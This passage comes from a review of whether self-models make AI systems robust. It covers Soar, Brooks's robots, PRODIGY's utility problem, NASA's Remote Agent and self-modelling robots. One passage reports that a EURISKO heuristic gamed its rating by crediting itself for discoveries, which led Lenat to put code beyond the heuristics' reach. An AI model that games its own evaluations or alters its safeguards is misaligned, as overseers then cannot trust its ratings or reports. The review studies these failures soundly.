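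The proposal would also give programs more signals from their own processing. Its subject is the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of what Soar and similar architectures such as ACT-R and Sigma have in common. In other designs, including MIDCA and Clarion, special modules sit above ordinary reasoning and monitor it. Laird and colleagues would instead make new information available in working memory, where ordinary rules can respond to it. They propose three additions:

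- *Process-state buffers.* Each module reports on its current operation, for example whether a memory search succeeded, how certain its result is, or whether an answer seems to be known but out of reach. Perception can report surprise.
- *Episodic memory.* The program can reconstruct its earlier reasoning from stored episodes.
- *Hypothetical states.* The program can reason about imagined past or future situations with its usual knowledge, while keeping them distinct from the real one.

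Parts of this already exist. Soar has episodic memory, can represent hypothetical situations in its substates, and records why its rules have failed to select an action. But it has nothing like Sigma's signal for how desirable a situation is.

In another example, a program playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe" as a possible answer. Its memory for facts marks the word as uncommon. Its episodic memory finds no occasion on which "tripe" was the answer, but gives the word a high familiarity signal. The program concludes that an uncommon word would be so familiar only if it had already been a Wordle answer, so it discards "tripe". The program could have played the word without reaching an impasse, so signals like these might expose some of the confident mistakes that impasses miss. But they help only if they are accurate and the program interprets them correctly. The word might be familiar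 because the program has often guessed it, in which case the program has discarded a good candidate.

Laird and colleagues illustrate the proposal with the robot, the Wordle player and a chess program that compares possible moves in a substate, but they report no experiments testing it. They also do not specify most of the learned or built-in knowledge that a program would need to use the new signals, and that knowledge might be the hardest part to supply.

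### What researchers measured

The early experiments did show that one architecture could handle many kinds of task. By 1987 Soar had learned while solving simple algebra problems, logical syllogisms and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, as well as the two larger design tasks. Steier and colleagues emphasise that the same learning mechanism worked in all of them, whereas earlier systems had mostly used special-purpose methods.

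They also measured how much chunking reduced the number of decision cycles that a program needed. The figures for R1-Soar and Cypress-Soar below are all converted to percentages:

| Program | Later in the same problem | Same problem again | Different problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Soar | 41–72% fewer | 95–99.5% fewer | Little effect |
| Cypress-Soar | Almost 70% fewer in one run | 90–97% fewer | 10–20% fewer |

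Chunking greatly reduced the work of repeating a problem, but helped much less when the problem changed. Steier and colleagues expected more transfer between algorithms if they had reimplemented all of the original Cypress system, and the small puzzles did show some transfer between tasks. But brittleness concerns unfamiliar situations, and chunking saved the most work in familiar ones. The savings were also measured in decision cycles, so they don't show whether each cycle took longer as the number of rules grew.

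Soar has also done demanding practical work. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft. It could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions, communicate with people and accept new orders in flight. In Synthetic Theater of War, a 1997 training exercise, it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break.

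The 48-hour run is good evidence that a Soar program can operate for a long time in a changing environment, but much weaker evidence that reflection was the cause. Jones and colleagues describe the innovation as mainly one of scale and integration, and the pilots could carry out complex plans and keep track of the situation around them. The run also does not show how quickly the pilots would have recovered if their knowledge had been wrong or part of the system had failed.

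### Why an off switch would not settle the question

There appears to be no published study that compares how well Soar recovers from faults with and without reflection. IMPROV is the closest in subject, because it repairs incorrect knowledge. Laird, Pearson and Huffman believed that their agents could learn things that an agent with a single level of control could not. But they gave the combined agent just enough knowledge for simple examples like the buttons, to show that the approach was feasible.

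Removing impasses from Soar to test the value of reflection would also remove planning and learning. Without impasses, a program would stop at the first tie. It also could not break a complex action into steps, which it does in subgoals, or form chunks, which are summaries of subgoals. A programmer could keep the program running by writing enough rules to settle every decision in advance, but the two versions would then have different knowledge. If the complete version did better, the result would show that Soar depends on its subgoals, which already follows from its design.

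Experimenters could test Soar's handling of ties separately by comparing two versions with the same computing budget. One would choose at random between tied operators, and the other would create a subgoal and look ahead. But this would mainly measure the value of looking ahead, which a program can do without first detecting a gap in its knowledge.

The process-state buffers in the 2025 proposal would allow a cleaner experiment. A researcher could leave the rules, subgoals, memories and learning in place and hide only the reports of confidence, familiarity and surprise. The researcher would then test the system with and without those reports on the same faults, including some caused by incorrect rules with high confidence ratings. Any difference in recovery would come from the extra self-description.

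## The case that robustness comes without self-models

A sceptic can accept the results of Soar and the metacognitive loop and still doubt that self-models produced them. Insects cope with a changing world, presumably without examining their own reasoning. Self-models also take time to build and consult, and a program that can alter itself can do damage that a simpler program cannot. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to show how much a robot could do without a central model of the world or of itself.

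### Sensing instead of modelling

Many mobile robots of the early 1980s sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, used it to make a plan and then carried out the plan. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the model was wrong and the plan could fail. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks replaced this sequence with layers that ran at the same time, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override signals in the lower ones, but the lower layers could work without them.

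Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and complete, so a robot only has to sense the right parts of it often enough. One example is Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices taking empty drink cans from desks. When Herbert had lined itself up with a can, the part that had found the can sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move because the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

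Herbert's design is almost the opposite of the metacognitive loop, which attaches a prediction to every action and would treat a can that arrived early as an anomaly to assess. Herbert made no prediction about the can, so it needed no procedure for handling a failed one. It did sense its own wheels, but it read their current state directly rather than consulting a stored description of itself.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks applied the argument to brittleness. A system that relies on one central model may fail completely when the model is wrong. If separate layers work in parallel, an unexpected change will probably disable some of them and leave others running. A robot in an unfamiliar building might lose its ability to explore but still avoid the walls. Brooks expected performance to decline gradually as the surroundings became stranger. This kind of robustness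 differs from perturbation tolerance because the robot keeps some of its abilities, but nothing in the design ensures that it will recover the rest.

The robots supported this argument because they worked in ordinary laboratories and offices, where people moved about and changed things. But Brooks did not run a controlled comparison with robots that had self-models. The robots' tasks also suited the method, because their sensors could usually supply the information they needed when they needed it. A medical program cannot sense that a patient will die next week, and observing the track cannot show a train planner what a user meant. Brooks left open how many layers a designer could add before their interactions became unmanageable, and how complex behaviour could become without central representations.

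Faulty sensors are a further difficulty, because a robot that uses the world as its model depends entirely on its sensors. The driverless vehicle that pushed against a chain-link fence could not see the fence, so looking again would not have helped. Under Brooks's approach, a designer could simply add a layer that backs the vehicle away whenever its motors are running but it isn't moving. That layer might have saved the motors without any diagnosis, but the designer would have had to think of it beforehand.

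### When learning makes a program slower

The sceptics' second argument concerns overhead, and much of the evidence comes from programs that learned by examining their own problem solving. One was PRODIGY, a planner developed at Carnegie Mellon University. After working on a problem, it selected decisions from its reasoning trace, tried to explain why they had succeeded or failed, and turned each explanation into a rule for making similar decisions, such as rejecting a choice that was bound to fail. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of Steven Minton's 1988 book on the system, points out that these explanations drew on a theory of the problem solver as well as a theory of the task. PRODIGY therefore had a self-model in the full sense.

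A rule that prevents useless search saves time when it applies. But the program also has to check whether it applies, and it pays for that check even when the answer is no. If it learns many rules that it seldom uses, or a few that are slow to check, it can end up slower than before it learned anything. Researchers call this the utility problem. Minton measured the value of a rule as

Utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of checking

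The frequency is the proportion of checks in which the rule applies. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule takes 4 milliseconds to check, applies in 5% of checks and saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies. Its utility is 200 × 0.05 − 4, a gain of 6 milliseconds per check. If the check took 15 milliseconds, the rule would lose 5 milliseconds per check. If the check still took 4 milliseconds but the rule applied in only 1% of cases, it would lose 2 milliseconds per check. A rule that speeds a program up can therefore slow it down when the program's problems change, even though the rule is still correct.

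Minton's solution was to have PRODIGY measure whether each rule saved time. It estimated the saving from the example that had produced the rule, then monitored the rule in use and discarded it if it took more time than it saved. Zito-Wolf reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules. With those, it solved problems two to three times faster in three test domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop). Hand-written rules gave a similar improvement. Minton also examined how much each part of the learning process contributed and found that the utility check was critical.

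This weakens the sceptics' case considerably, because the check is a form of self-monitoring. PRODIGY kept a model of its own performance and used it to repair a problem that its learning had caused. But the check was fallible, as Zito-Wolf explains, because PRODIGY could give poor rules some of the credit for savings that good rules had produced, and so rate both incorrectly. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, criticised PRODIGY for estimating features of the whole range of problems from a single example. They designed a replacement that adopts a rule only when it is highly likely to improve the current planner, including the rules it already has.

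Oren Etzioni asked whether PRODIGY needed to observe its own problem solving. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) argued that its success depended on whether the tasks allowed explanations that did not refer back to themselves. The theory predicted that STATIC, a program that transforms the description of a task in advance, could match PRODIGY's learning in some cases. In those cases, the benefit would come from analysing the task well, and PRODIGY would not need a record of its past reasoning.

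### Fewer steps, longer steps

The early experiments on chunking, Soar's way of learning new rules, had shown that it saved steps, but not whether each step took longer. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured both effects on eight small tasks by counting the actions Soar's rules carried out and timing the matching process that tests which rules apply. The table gives their results as the change after chunking, so a figure above 1 in the last column means Soar spent more time on matching than before.

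| Task | Number of actions divided by | Time per action multiplied by | Total match time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6.6 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 2-Queens | 5.2 | 17 | 3.1 |
| Grid | 13.5 | 17 | 1.2 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Farmer | 11.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Water jug | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in every task, but in four of them the remaining actions became so slow that chunking saved no time. The worst case was the magic square, a puzzle in which numbers must add up to the same total in every direction. Learning only five rules made each action 25 times slower and quadrupled the match time.

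The grid task shows how a single rule can do this. Soar has to find a path between two points four steps apart on a grid. It learns a rule that applies whenever some path of four connected points leads from the current position to the goal. The rule is general enough to cover any such pair of points in any direction, but Soar's matching process looks for every way to satisfy a rule's conditions. It follows 4 possible first steps, then 16 two-step paths, 64 three-step paths and 256 four-step paths, generating 340 partial matches in all. Before Soar learned the rule, each step required only 4. The matching process also can't use advice about which direction to try, as the original problem solving could.

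With longer paths, the number of partial matches grows exponentially. Tambe and colleagues note that matching these rules is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also considered letting Soar weigh the benefits of its rules against the computation they require, as PRODIGY did, but Soar's design prevents it from inspecting its rules. A fixed time limit on matching would avoid the worst delays, but might interrupt a rule that was controlling an important device.

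Instead, they restricted what the rules could express. In the original grid, a point could have several neighbours under the single label "connected". In the restricted version, each label could have only one value, so a point had one neighbour "up", one "right" and so on. A rule learned from a path then specified the path's directions, such as up, right, up, right, and required only 4 partial matches. With this restriction, the computation needed to match a rule grew in proportion to its number of conditions.

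The restriction worked on all four slow tasks. On the magic square, chunking had raised the solving time from 13.9 seconds to 18.7, but with restricted rules it cut the time from 12.6 seconds to 2.7. However, some rules became less general. A rule for going up, right, up, right does not help with a path that goes left and down, so Soar needed 142 rules to cover the grid problems that 17 had covered before, and it had to solve more problems to learn them. This matters for brittleness because general rules are the most likely to help in a situation slightly different from those the program has encountered.

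Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, found a way to keep the more expressive rules. They replaced chunking in Soar with a standard method of learning from explanations, then analysed which of its steps increased the computation needed to run the rules. Those steps discarded information. For example, when the program condensed an episode of problem solving into a rule, it left out the knowledge that had guided its search, because that knowledge did not affect whether the answer was correct. The rule therefore explored paths that the original problem solving had avoided.

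With the standard learning method, grid problems with six-step paths took about eight times as long as without learning, and those with seven-step paths took about eighty times as long. On the task of placing four queens on a board, the program ran out of memory before it finished learning. When Kim and Rosenbloom restored the missing information, the grid problems took less than half as long as without learning. They also proved that, in the same situation, matching one of the new rules never takes more work than the problem solving it replaces. The remedy was therefore to preserve more of the program's record of its own reasoning, which is evidence against the view that such records are merely a burden.

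### Forgetting

Even rules that are quick to match can slow a program down if there are enough of them. Faster matching methods have helped a great deal, and Kim and Rosenbloom cite work in which Soar learned more than a million rules while the computation needed for matching grew more slowly than their number. A program can also discard rules it has learned. Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, ran Soar on long series of problems and recorded which of its learned rules it used. In three of their domains, between 42% and 54% of the rules never fired again after Soar learned them.

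Kennedy and De Jong took a Soar program that controlled a tank in a simulated battle and removed any learned rule that had gone unused for 5,000 decision cycles. The program spent significantly less total time choosing its actions in ten runs with this forgetting than in ten runs without it. It kept all the knowledge it had started with, so forgetting could slow it down but not take away its basic ability to solve problems. Soar's design gives its reasoning no access to data about rule use, so Kennedy and De Jong collected the data through the user interface. The self-monitoring that helped the program therefore took place outside Soar's own reasoning.

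The utility problem also occurs outside Soar. *Long-Term Symbolic Learning in Soar and ACT-R*, by Kennedy and Trafton, found that both architectures eventually stopped learning new rules on a simple task with three blocks, but that their performance declined with continued learning. It also describes an earlier system, by Shaul Markovitch and Paul Scott, that learned from 5,000 training problems and then performed best after losing about 90% of what it had learned. The rules that system learned were sequences of moves, not descriptions of its reasoning. The utility problem therefore results from accumulating rules, and it also affects systems without a self-model.

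### Deciding how to think

Self-monitoring can also take a lot of computation in a program that doesn't learn. A system that can choose what to think about has to decide how to divide its time. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm examined this choice in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003). In one version, an agent has a limited total time to divide among several separate problems, and it knows how much any given amount of thought will improve its solution to each. They proved that finding the best division is NP-complete even in this version, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

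Dividing thinking time among problems can be difficult, as an invented example shows. An agent has ten minutes and three problems. The first needs six minutes of thought and is worth 8 points, while the other two need five minutes each and are worth 5 points each. An unfinished problem earns nothing. The first problem offers the most points, both in total and per minute, but choosing it leaves four minutes that the agent cannot use. The agent would do better to solve the other two, for 10 points. With three problems it can compare all the combinations, but each additional problem doubles their number. Real systems face a harder choice, because they seldom know in advance how much a period of thought will achieve.

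Conitzer's later paper, *Metareasoning as a Formal Computational Problem* (2008), discusses ways of dealing with these results. The proofs concern the best possible decision in the hardest cases, but a system may do well with a decision that is merely good, and some cases are easy. For example, if each extra minute spent on a problem helps less than the one before, the agent can divide its time optimally by always giving the next minute to the problem that will gain most from it. The metacognitive loop avoids most of the difficulty by choosing from a short list of responses. The hardness results do rule out a general guarantee that a system will spend its time on self-examination wisely, so experimenters have to measure whether it does.

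### Rules that act on the system itself

The third objection is that a self-model gives a system new ways to fail. The best-known examples come from EURISKO, a program that Lenat built several years before he proposed broad general knowledge as the cure for brittleness. EURISKO stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same form as the other things it reasoned about, so it could use them to examine, modify and create other heuristics. It also rated the worth of each heuristic, which influenced how it used them. This worked well enough that Lenat won a national war-game tournament in 1981 with a fleet EURISKO designed.

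In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described a new heuristic that quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. He found that it did nothing useful, but whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of those responsible. Another heuristic was to delete every heuristic that the program had created. EURISKO had created that one too and happened to delete it early, which ended the problem.

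Neither fault could have occurred in a program whose rules could not access its ratings or each other. The first is also particularly hard to detect from inside the program, because the heuristic had corrupted the ratings used to judge it, and a monitor that relied on them would have missed the fault. Lenat responded by putting a small part of the program's code out of the heuristics' reach, since they could otherwise have altered any safeguard.

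The solution suggests that the danger came more from unrestricted power to change the system than from self-description. Other designs limit that power. Soar's rules cannot inspect or rewrite one another, and PRODIGY's learned rules could only select, reject or rank the options at a decision, so they could not give themselves credit. The metacognitive loop has to change the system to repair it, but its designers can restrict it to an approved list of changes. Such limits also restrict repair, because a monitor that cannot change a faulty component has to work around it or ask someone else to fix it.

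### Slowness and brittleness

None of the experiments on the utility problem introduced a fault and measured recovery. They show that self-examination can waste time, which is different from brittleness, though the two can be hard to separate. *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL* (Segre, Elkan and Russell, 1991) illustrates this difficulty with invented results for two versions of a program, one of which learns as it works through five problems. The totals below include time spent on failed attempts.

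| Time limit per problem | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 solved in 2.5 seconds | 3 solved in 3.0 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 4 solved in 4.5 seconds | 5 solved in 3.6 seconds |
| Long enough to solve all five | 5 solved in 7.5 seconds | 5 solved in 3.6 seconds |

With the shortest time limit, learning seems to make the program slower and less capable. With a three-second limit, learning lets it solve a problem it previously couldn't. Comparing only the problems that both versions solved would miss this benefit, because learning slows the program on the easier problems and helps most with the hardest one. Segre and colleagues therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from total times under a single limit.

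Learning to solve problems faster does not extend what a program knows, either. Zito-Wolf observes that PRODIGY could learn only what its existing theories implied, and that it needed those theories to be complete and correct. Such learning might have let MYCIN give its cholera advice more quickly, but the advice would have been just as dangerous.

Slowness makes a system brittle when it has to meet deadlines. Kim and Rosenbloom argue that an average improvement cannot protect an autonomous system from a catastrophic delay at a crucial moment, and that without a guaranteed limit on delays, the only option had been to switch such learning off. A robot might save time with a new rule on a thousand occasions, then crash into a wall on the next because the rule took a full second to match.

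## The case for self-models checked against the physical world

EURISKO's worthless heuristic kept its high rating because the program judged its rules by records that the rules could alter. A model of hardware is easier to check. If a spacecraft's software predicts that opening a valve will start a flow of fuel, it can check the prediction with a flow meter. Some engineers and roboticists therefore think self-models are worth the effort when they describe a machine's physical parts and the machine compares them with sensor readings as it works. Such machines sense the world often, as Brooks recommended, but they also use the readings to correct a description of themselves.

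### Diagnosing a stuck valve

Model-based diagnosis finds faults by reasoning from a description of how a machine works. The designer lists the machine's components, their connections and the modes each component can be in. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) give the example of a valve with four modes: open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. Each mode has a simple rule for how the valve behaves, such as that nothing flows through it when it is closed.

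Suppose a main valve and a backup valve can each feed fuel to an engine. A flow meter measures the fuel reaching the engine, and an accelerometer measures the engine's thrust. The tank is full, and the software has just sent the command to open the main valve.

1. *Predict.* If the valve has opened, fuel should flow and the engine should push the spacecraft forward.
2. *Compare.* The flow meter reads zero and the accelerometer registers no push, so something has failed.
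3. *Explain.* The software looks for the smallest set of faults that would produce both readings. A stuck valve would do so alone. If the valve did open, both instruments must be wrong.
4. *Reconfigure.* The software looks for the cheapest commands that would get the engine firing despite the stuck valve. It opens the backup valve and checks the readings again.

The smallest set of faults is usually the most likely, because independent faults seldom coincide. If the valve sticks once in 1,000 attempts and each instrument gives a wrong reading once in 100, both instruments will be wrong only once in 10,000. The stuck valve is then ten times as likely. But if each instrument is wrong once in 10 readings, both will be wrong once in 100, and the explanation with two faults becomes more likely. NASA's diagnosis program, Livingstone, therefore searches for the most likely combination of modes.

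An alarm that sounded whenever the engine seemed not to fire would go off in both cases, but they need different responses. If the valve is stuck, opening the backup valve solves the problem. If the instruments are wrong, the engine is already firing, and opening the backup valve could give it too much fuel.

*A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams, 1996) presents Livingstone as a program that can make substantial deductions between sensing a change and responding to it. Its models are easier to write and less sensitive to small errors because they use rough categories such as "high" and "low" instead of exact quantities. Livingstone uses the same model to find a fault and choose a repair, so engineers don't have to write a separate plan for every failure.

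Every component that can fail also has an "unknown" mode, which is consistent with any behaviour. Bernard and colleagues explain that Livingstone can use this mode to infer that a component has failed in a way nobody foresaw. This only partly addresses brittleness, because the program can stop relying on the component but cannot predict what it will do next.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 Livingstone helped control Deep Space 1, a NASA probe that tested new technologies. Livingstone was one of three main parts of a system called Remote Agent. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule, and a program called the Executive carried it out by sending commands. Livingstone monitored the commands and sensor readings, reported the state of the hardware to the Executive and recommended repairs. If no repair worked, the Executive put the spacecraft into a standby state and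 requested a new schedule from the planner.

The team could not count on anything breaking during the test, so it simulated faults by feeding Remote Agent false readings. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), an announcement from the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, describes four:

| Simulated fault | Remote Agent's response |
|---|---|
| The camera would not switch off | Made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using |
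| An electronics unit failed | Restarted the unit |
| A sensor failed | Identified the sensor as faulty, and not the device it was measuring |
| A thruster was stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

The thruster fault shows that a diagnosis needs to be just precise enough to identify a response that will work. The readings indicated only that the spacecraft was pointing in the wrong direction. From this, Livingstone could infer that one of two valves was stuck closed, but could not determine which. It recommended a way of controlling the spacecraft that would work in either case.

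Remote Agent handled all four faults, but they were not a hard test of its self-model. The engineers had chosen the faults well in advance and had given the switches and thruster valves in Livingstone's model "stuck" modes that matched them. Before the flight, they had also tested the program on the failures they thought most likely. The flight did not compare Remote Agent with a version that lacked Livingstone, so it cannot show how much better Remote Agent was than a spacecraft's usual fault protection. NASA later tried a more powerful version of Livingstone on its Earth Observing-1 satellite. The early results were encouraging, according to the Space.com article *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*, but those faults were simulated too.

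### A fault outside the model

A real fault interrupted the test less than 24 hours after it began. On the morning of 18 May, Remote Agent failed to turn off the probe's ion engine on schedule. The Executive had stopped carrying out its plan, although the spacecraft was healthy and the rest of Remote Agent was still running.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains what had happened. Two tasks were running at the same time and sending each other signals. The first task would check for a new signal and, if there was none, sleep until one arrived. During the flight, a signal arrived between the check and the sleep. The first task missed it and waited for another, while the second waited for a reply. Neither could continue, a condition called deadlock. The programmers could have prevented it by making the check and the start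 of the wait a single step that nothing could interrupt.

The fault depended on such unlikely timing that it had never appeared in ground testing, which JPL put at about 3,000 runs, and further testing could have missed it indefinitely. In 1997 Havelund and colleagues had found an error of exactly the same form in a different part of the Executive. They used model checking, which systematically examines every order in which a simplified program's steps can occur. That check had ended before the programmers wrote the code that failed in flight.

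Livingstone could not diagnose the deadlock because its self-model covered hardware (the ion engine, power switches, thrusters, valves, communication links and sensors) but not the Executive's tasks or the signals between them. The Executive had commanded the engine to fire and had never commanded it to stop, so the firing engine matched the model and Livingstone found no fault. The "unknown" mode did not help because it applies only to components in the model. The planner had a small model of Remote Agent's own activities, but used it for purposes such as reserving time to make the next plan.

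Adding the Executive to Livingstone's model might not have been enough either, because Livingstone's repairs reached the spacecraft through the Executive, which had stopped. A timer outside the Executive could have detected the problem without any diagnosis, by raising an alarm when the engine ran past its scheduled stop. The metacognitive loop relies on expectations like this scheduled stop.

People diagnosed the error, though JPL quotes a developer who credited Remote Agent with "providing a list of possible reasons for the bug". *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes a smaller role for the software. The team sent low-level commands through the Executive to gather information, stopped the experiment and identified the error that afternoon. Remote Agent had achieved about 70% of its objectives by then. The team designed a six-hour test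 for the rest and ran it on 21 May. Mission managers chose not to install the fix, because the team had not tested it enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in so short a time.

A second unplanned problem occurred during the six-hour test. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost between the spacecraft's main software and Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the engine. The mismatch did no harm, and Remote Agent completed its objectives. But the self-model was wrong even though the hardware it described was working, because checking a model against the world depends on the software that delivers the readings. Bernard and colleagues say that the team had known about this weakness and that resending the readings at intervals could have prevented the problem.

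### A robot that worked out its own shape

Engineers gave Livingstone a finished model, but the four-legged robot that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported on in 2006 built its own. The robot had eight motorised joints and could sense the tilt of its body. It started with a description of its possible parts but not of how they fitted together.

The robot first made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A computer then searched for body plans that would have produced the same tilt, and kept 15 candidates. It simulated many possible movements on all the candidates and chose the movement for which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the computer used the result to improve the candidates. After 16 movements, the computer took the best candidate and used it as a simulator to develop a way of walking.

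Disagreement between candidate self-models is a good guide for choosing movements. Suppose one candidate has a full-length left leg and another has a short one. If the robot waves its left leg in the air, both candidates might predict almost the same tilt, so the movement reveals little. If the robot puts its weight on that leg, only the second candidate predicts that the body will lean to the left, so this single movement can eliminate one of them.

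The researchers compared this method with two others that chose movements at random. One analysed all the results together at the end, and the other updated its candidates after each movement. All three made 16 movements and used similar amounts of computing.

| Method | Correct body plan before damage | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|
| Movements chosen by disagreement | 13 of 30 runs | 2.2 cm |
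| Random movements, analysed together | 7 of 30 runs | 5.6 cm |
| Random movements, analysed one at a time | 8 of 30 runs | 4.6 cm |

For the damage test, the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. The robot made another 16 movements, revised its model and developed a new gait that let it keep moving forward.

They also tested how well a model predicted real walking. Before the damage, they developed 30 gaits on the best model and ran them on the robot. The robot consistently moved forward, though not always by the predicted distance, probably because the simulation handled details such as friction poorly. Thirty random gaits produced no clear forward movement.

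These experiments are good evidence that a robot learns more about its body when it chooses informative movements, but weaker evidence that it needs a body model to recover from damage. Both alternatives in the table also built self-models, and random gaits are easy to beat because they involve no learning. The damage also suited the method, because the computer could then change the lengths of the limbs in its model but not their arrangement, so it could represent a shortened leg but not, for example, a leg attached in a new position.

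### Keeping the old model

Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, raise several objections to this approach. A robot may spend time modelling parts of its body that do not matter for the task. Even a fairly accurate model may produce a gait that fails on the real machine. Finding a correct model may also take many tests. In an earlier simulated experiment by Bongard and Lipson, identifying the body consistently took between 600 and 1,500 tests.

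Koos and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a simulation of its undamaged body and never updated it. After an injury, the robot tried a few gaits and recorded how far each result differed from the simulation. It used these differences to predict which other gaits would still match the simulation, then searched among those for a fast one. If a leg had broken, a gait that kept that leg off the ground would perform much the same in the simulation and in reality. The robot could find such a gait without identifying the broken leg.

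This method needed 25 tests on the robot and 20 minutes in total. Koos and colleagues found that it consistently did substantially better than the self-modelling algorithm from 2006 and two standard learning methods. One of the standard methods, policy gradient, needs no model of the body because it makes small changes to a gait and keeps the ones that help. The comparison therefore supports having a self-model but not repairing it after damage. However, the team was testing its own invention, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence.

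### Guided trial and error

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, made recovery much faster by doing most of the search for gaits before the robot was damaged. They simulated an intact six-legged robot and searched for many different kinds of good gaits, classifying them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each. Some of these gaits hardly used one or more of the legs.

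When the robot's speed drops, it tries the gait with the best prediction and measures how fast it actually walks. If the gait does badly, the robot lowers its prediction for that gait and for similar ones. In simplified form:

Predicted speed = speed in the simulation + correction from tests of similar gaits

The robot also gives a small bonus to gaits whose speed is uncertain, so that it doesn't keep trying similar gaits. It stops when it finds a gait at least 90% as fast as the best remaining prediction.

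In an invented example, the robot has lost its middle left leg. The map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait that depends on that leg, but the robot reaches only 0.05. It then lowers its predictions for other gaits that use the leg heavily. A gait that barely uses the leg keeps its prediction of 0.24, which is now the highest. The robot tries that gait, reaches 0.23 and stops searching, without ever identifying the missing leg.

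The table compares a standard hand-designed gait with the gaits the robot found. Speeds are in metres per second, and those in the last column are medians.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
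| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically took 66 seconds and 8 trials to recover. With the makeshift repair, it took about half a minute. Only 2 of 240 experiments reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the robot's standard for stopping. A robotic arm with eight joints adapted to 14 kinds of damage, usually in less than 30 seconds and fewer than 10 trials.

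Cully and colleagues present this as an alternative to self-diagnosis. They argue that diagnosis requires expensive sensors, that engineers cannot foresee every fault, and that a robot may have no plan for the fault it finds. The last point applies less to Livingstone, which works out repairs from its model, than to systems with a fixed list of responses.

But the robot still used a lot of knowledge about itself. The simulation included the shape and weight of its intact body, and the designers chose the measures that defined the kinds of gait. Building one map took 40 million simulated trials and about two weeks on a multi-core computer, though each robot design needed only one map. The map is a self-model by the definition used here, because it describes the robot's own performance and the robot uses it to decide what to do.

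The map also appears to have been essential. When Cully and colleagues removed it and applied a standard version of the same search method directly to the 36 settings that control a gait, the search found no working gait. This ablation suggests that the robot's trial and error depended on a self-model. The robot did not need to diagnose the damage because the map already contained many ways to walk, some of which happened to avoid the damaged part.

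A person sets how large a drop in performance starts the search, so the experiments did not test whether the robot could judge for itself when to adapt. Cully and colleagues left the effects of starting the search too early for future research.

### When a diagnosis is worth having

Trial and error suits a robot on a laboratory floor, where a bad gait wastes a few seconds, but on a spacecraft a bad guess can do lasting harm. Bernard and colleagues describe an electronics board on Deep Space 1 that controlled both the engine's direction and the angle of the solar panels. Restarting the board could fix a communication fault in the engine's controls, but the spacecraft would temporarily lose control of its panels. A system with a model of these connections can account for this side effect before it restarts the board, whereas a system that learns only from trials would discover it only after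 losing control of the panels.

A diagnosis can also be useful for more than one task. The map of gaits predicts how fast a robot will walk, so it helps little if the damaged robot has to climb or carry something. A corrected model of the body could help plan any of these movements. In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson described a method that lets robots learn a simulation of their own bodies from short videos of their movements, then use it to plan motions, detect damage and recover. Learning from video could weaken the objection that self-diagnosis needs expensive sensors.

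## Does a self-model add anything to noticing poor results? The grid-world tests

The six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues built began looking for a new gait when its speed fell too far. It used its knowledge of its own body only after this simple alarm had started the search. If such alarms are good enough, a system may not need a self-model to detect trouble. The Maryland group's 2006 experiments provide data on this question. Anderson, Oates, Chong and Perlis fitted several monitors to one simple learning program and changed its world halfway through each run.

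### A learner in a grid

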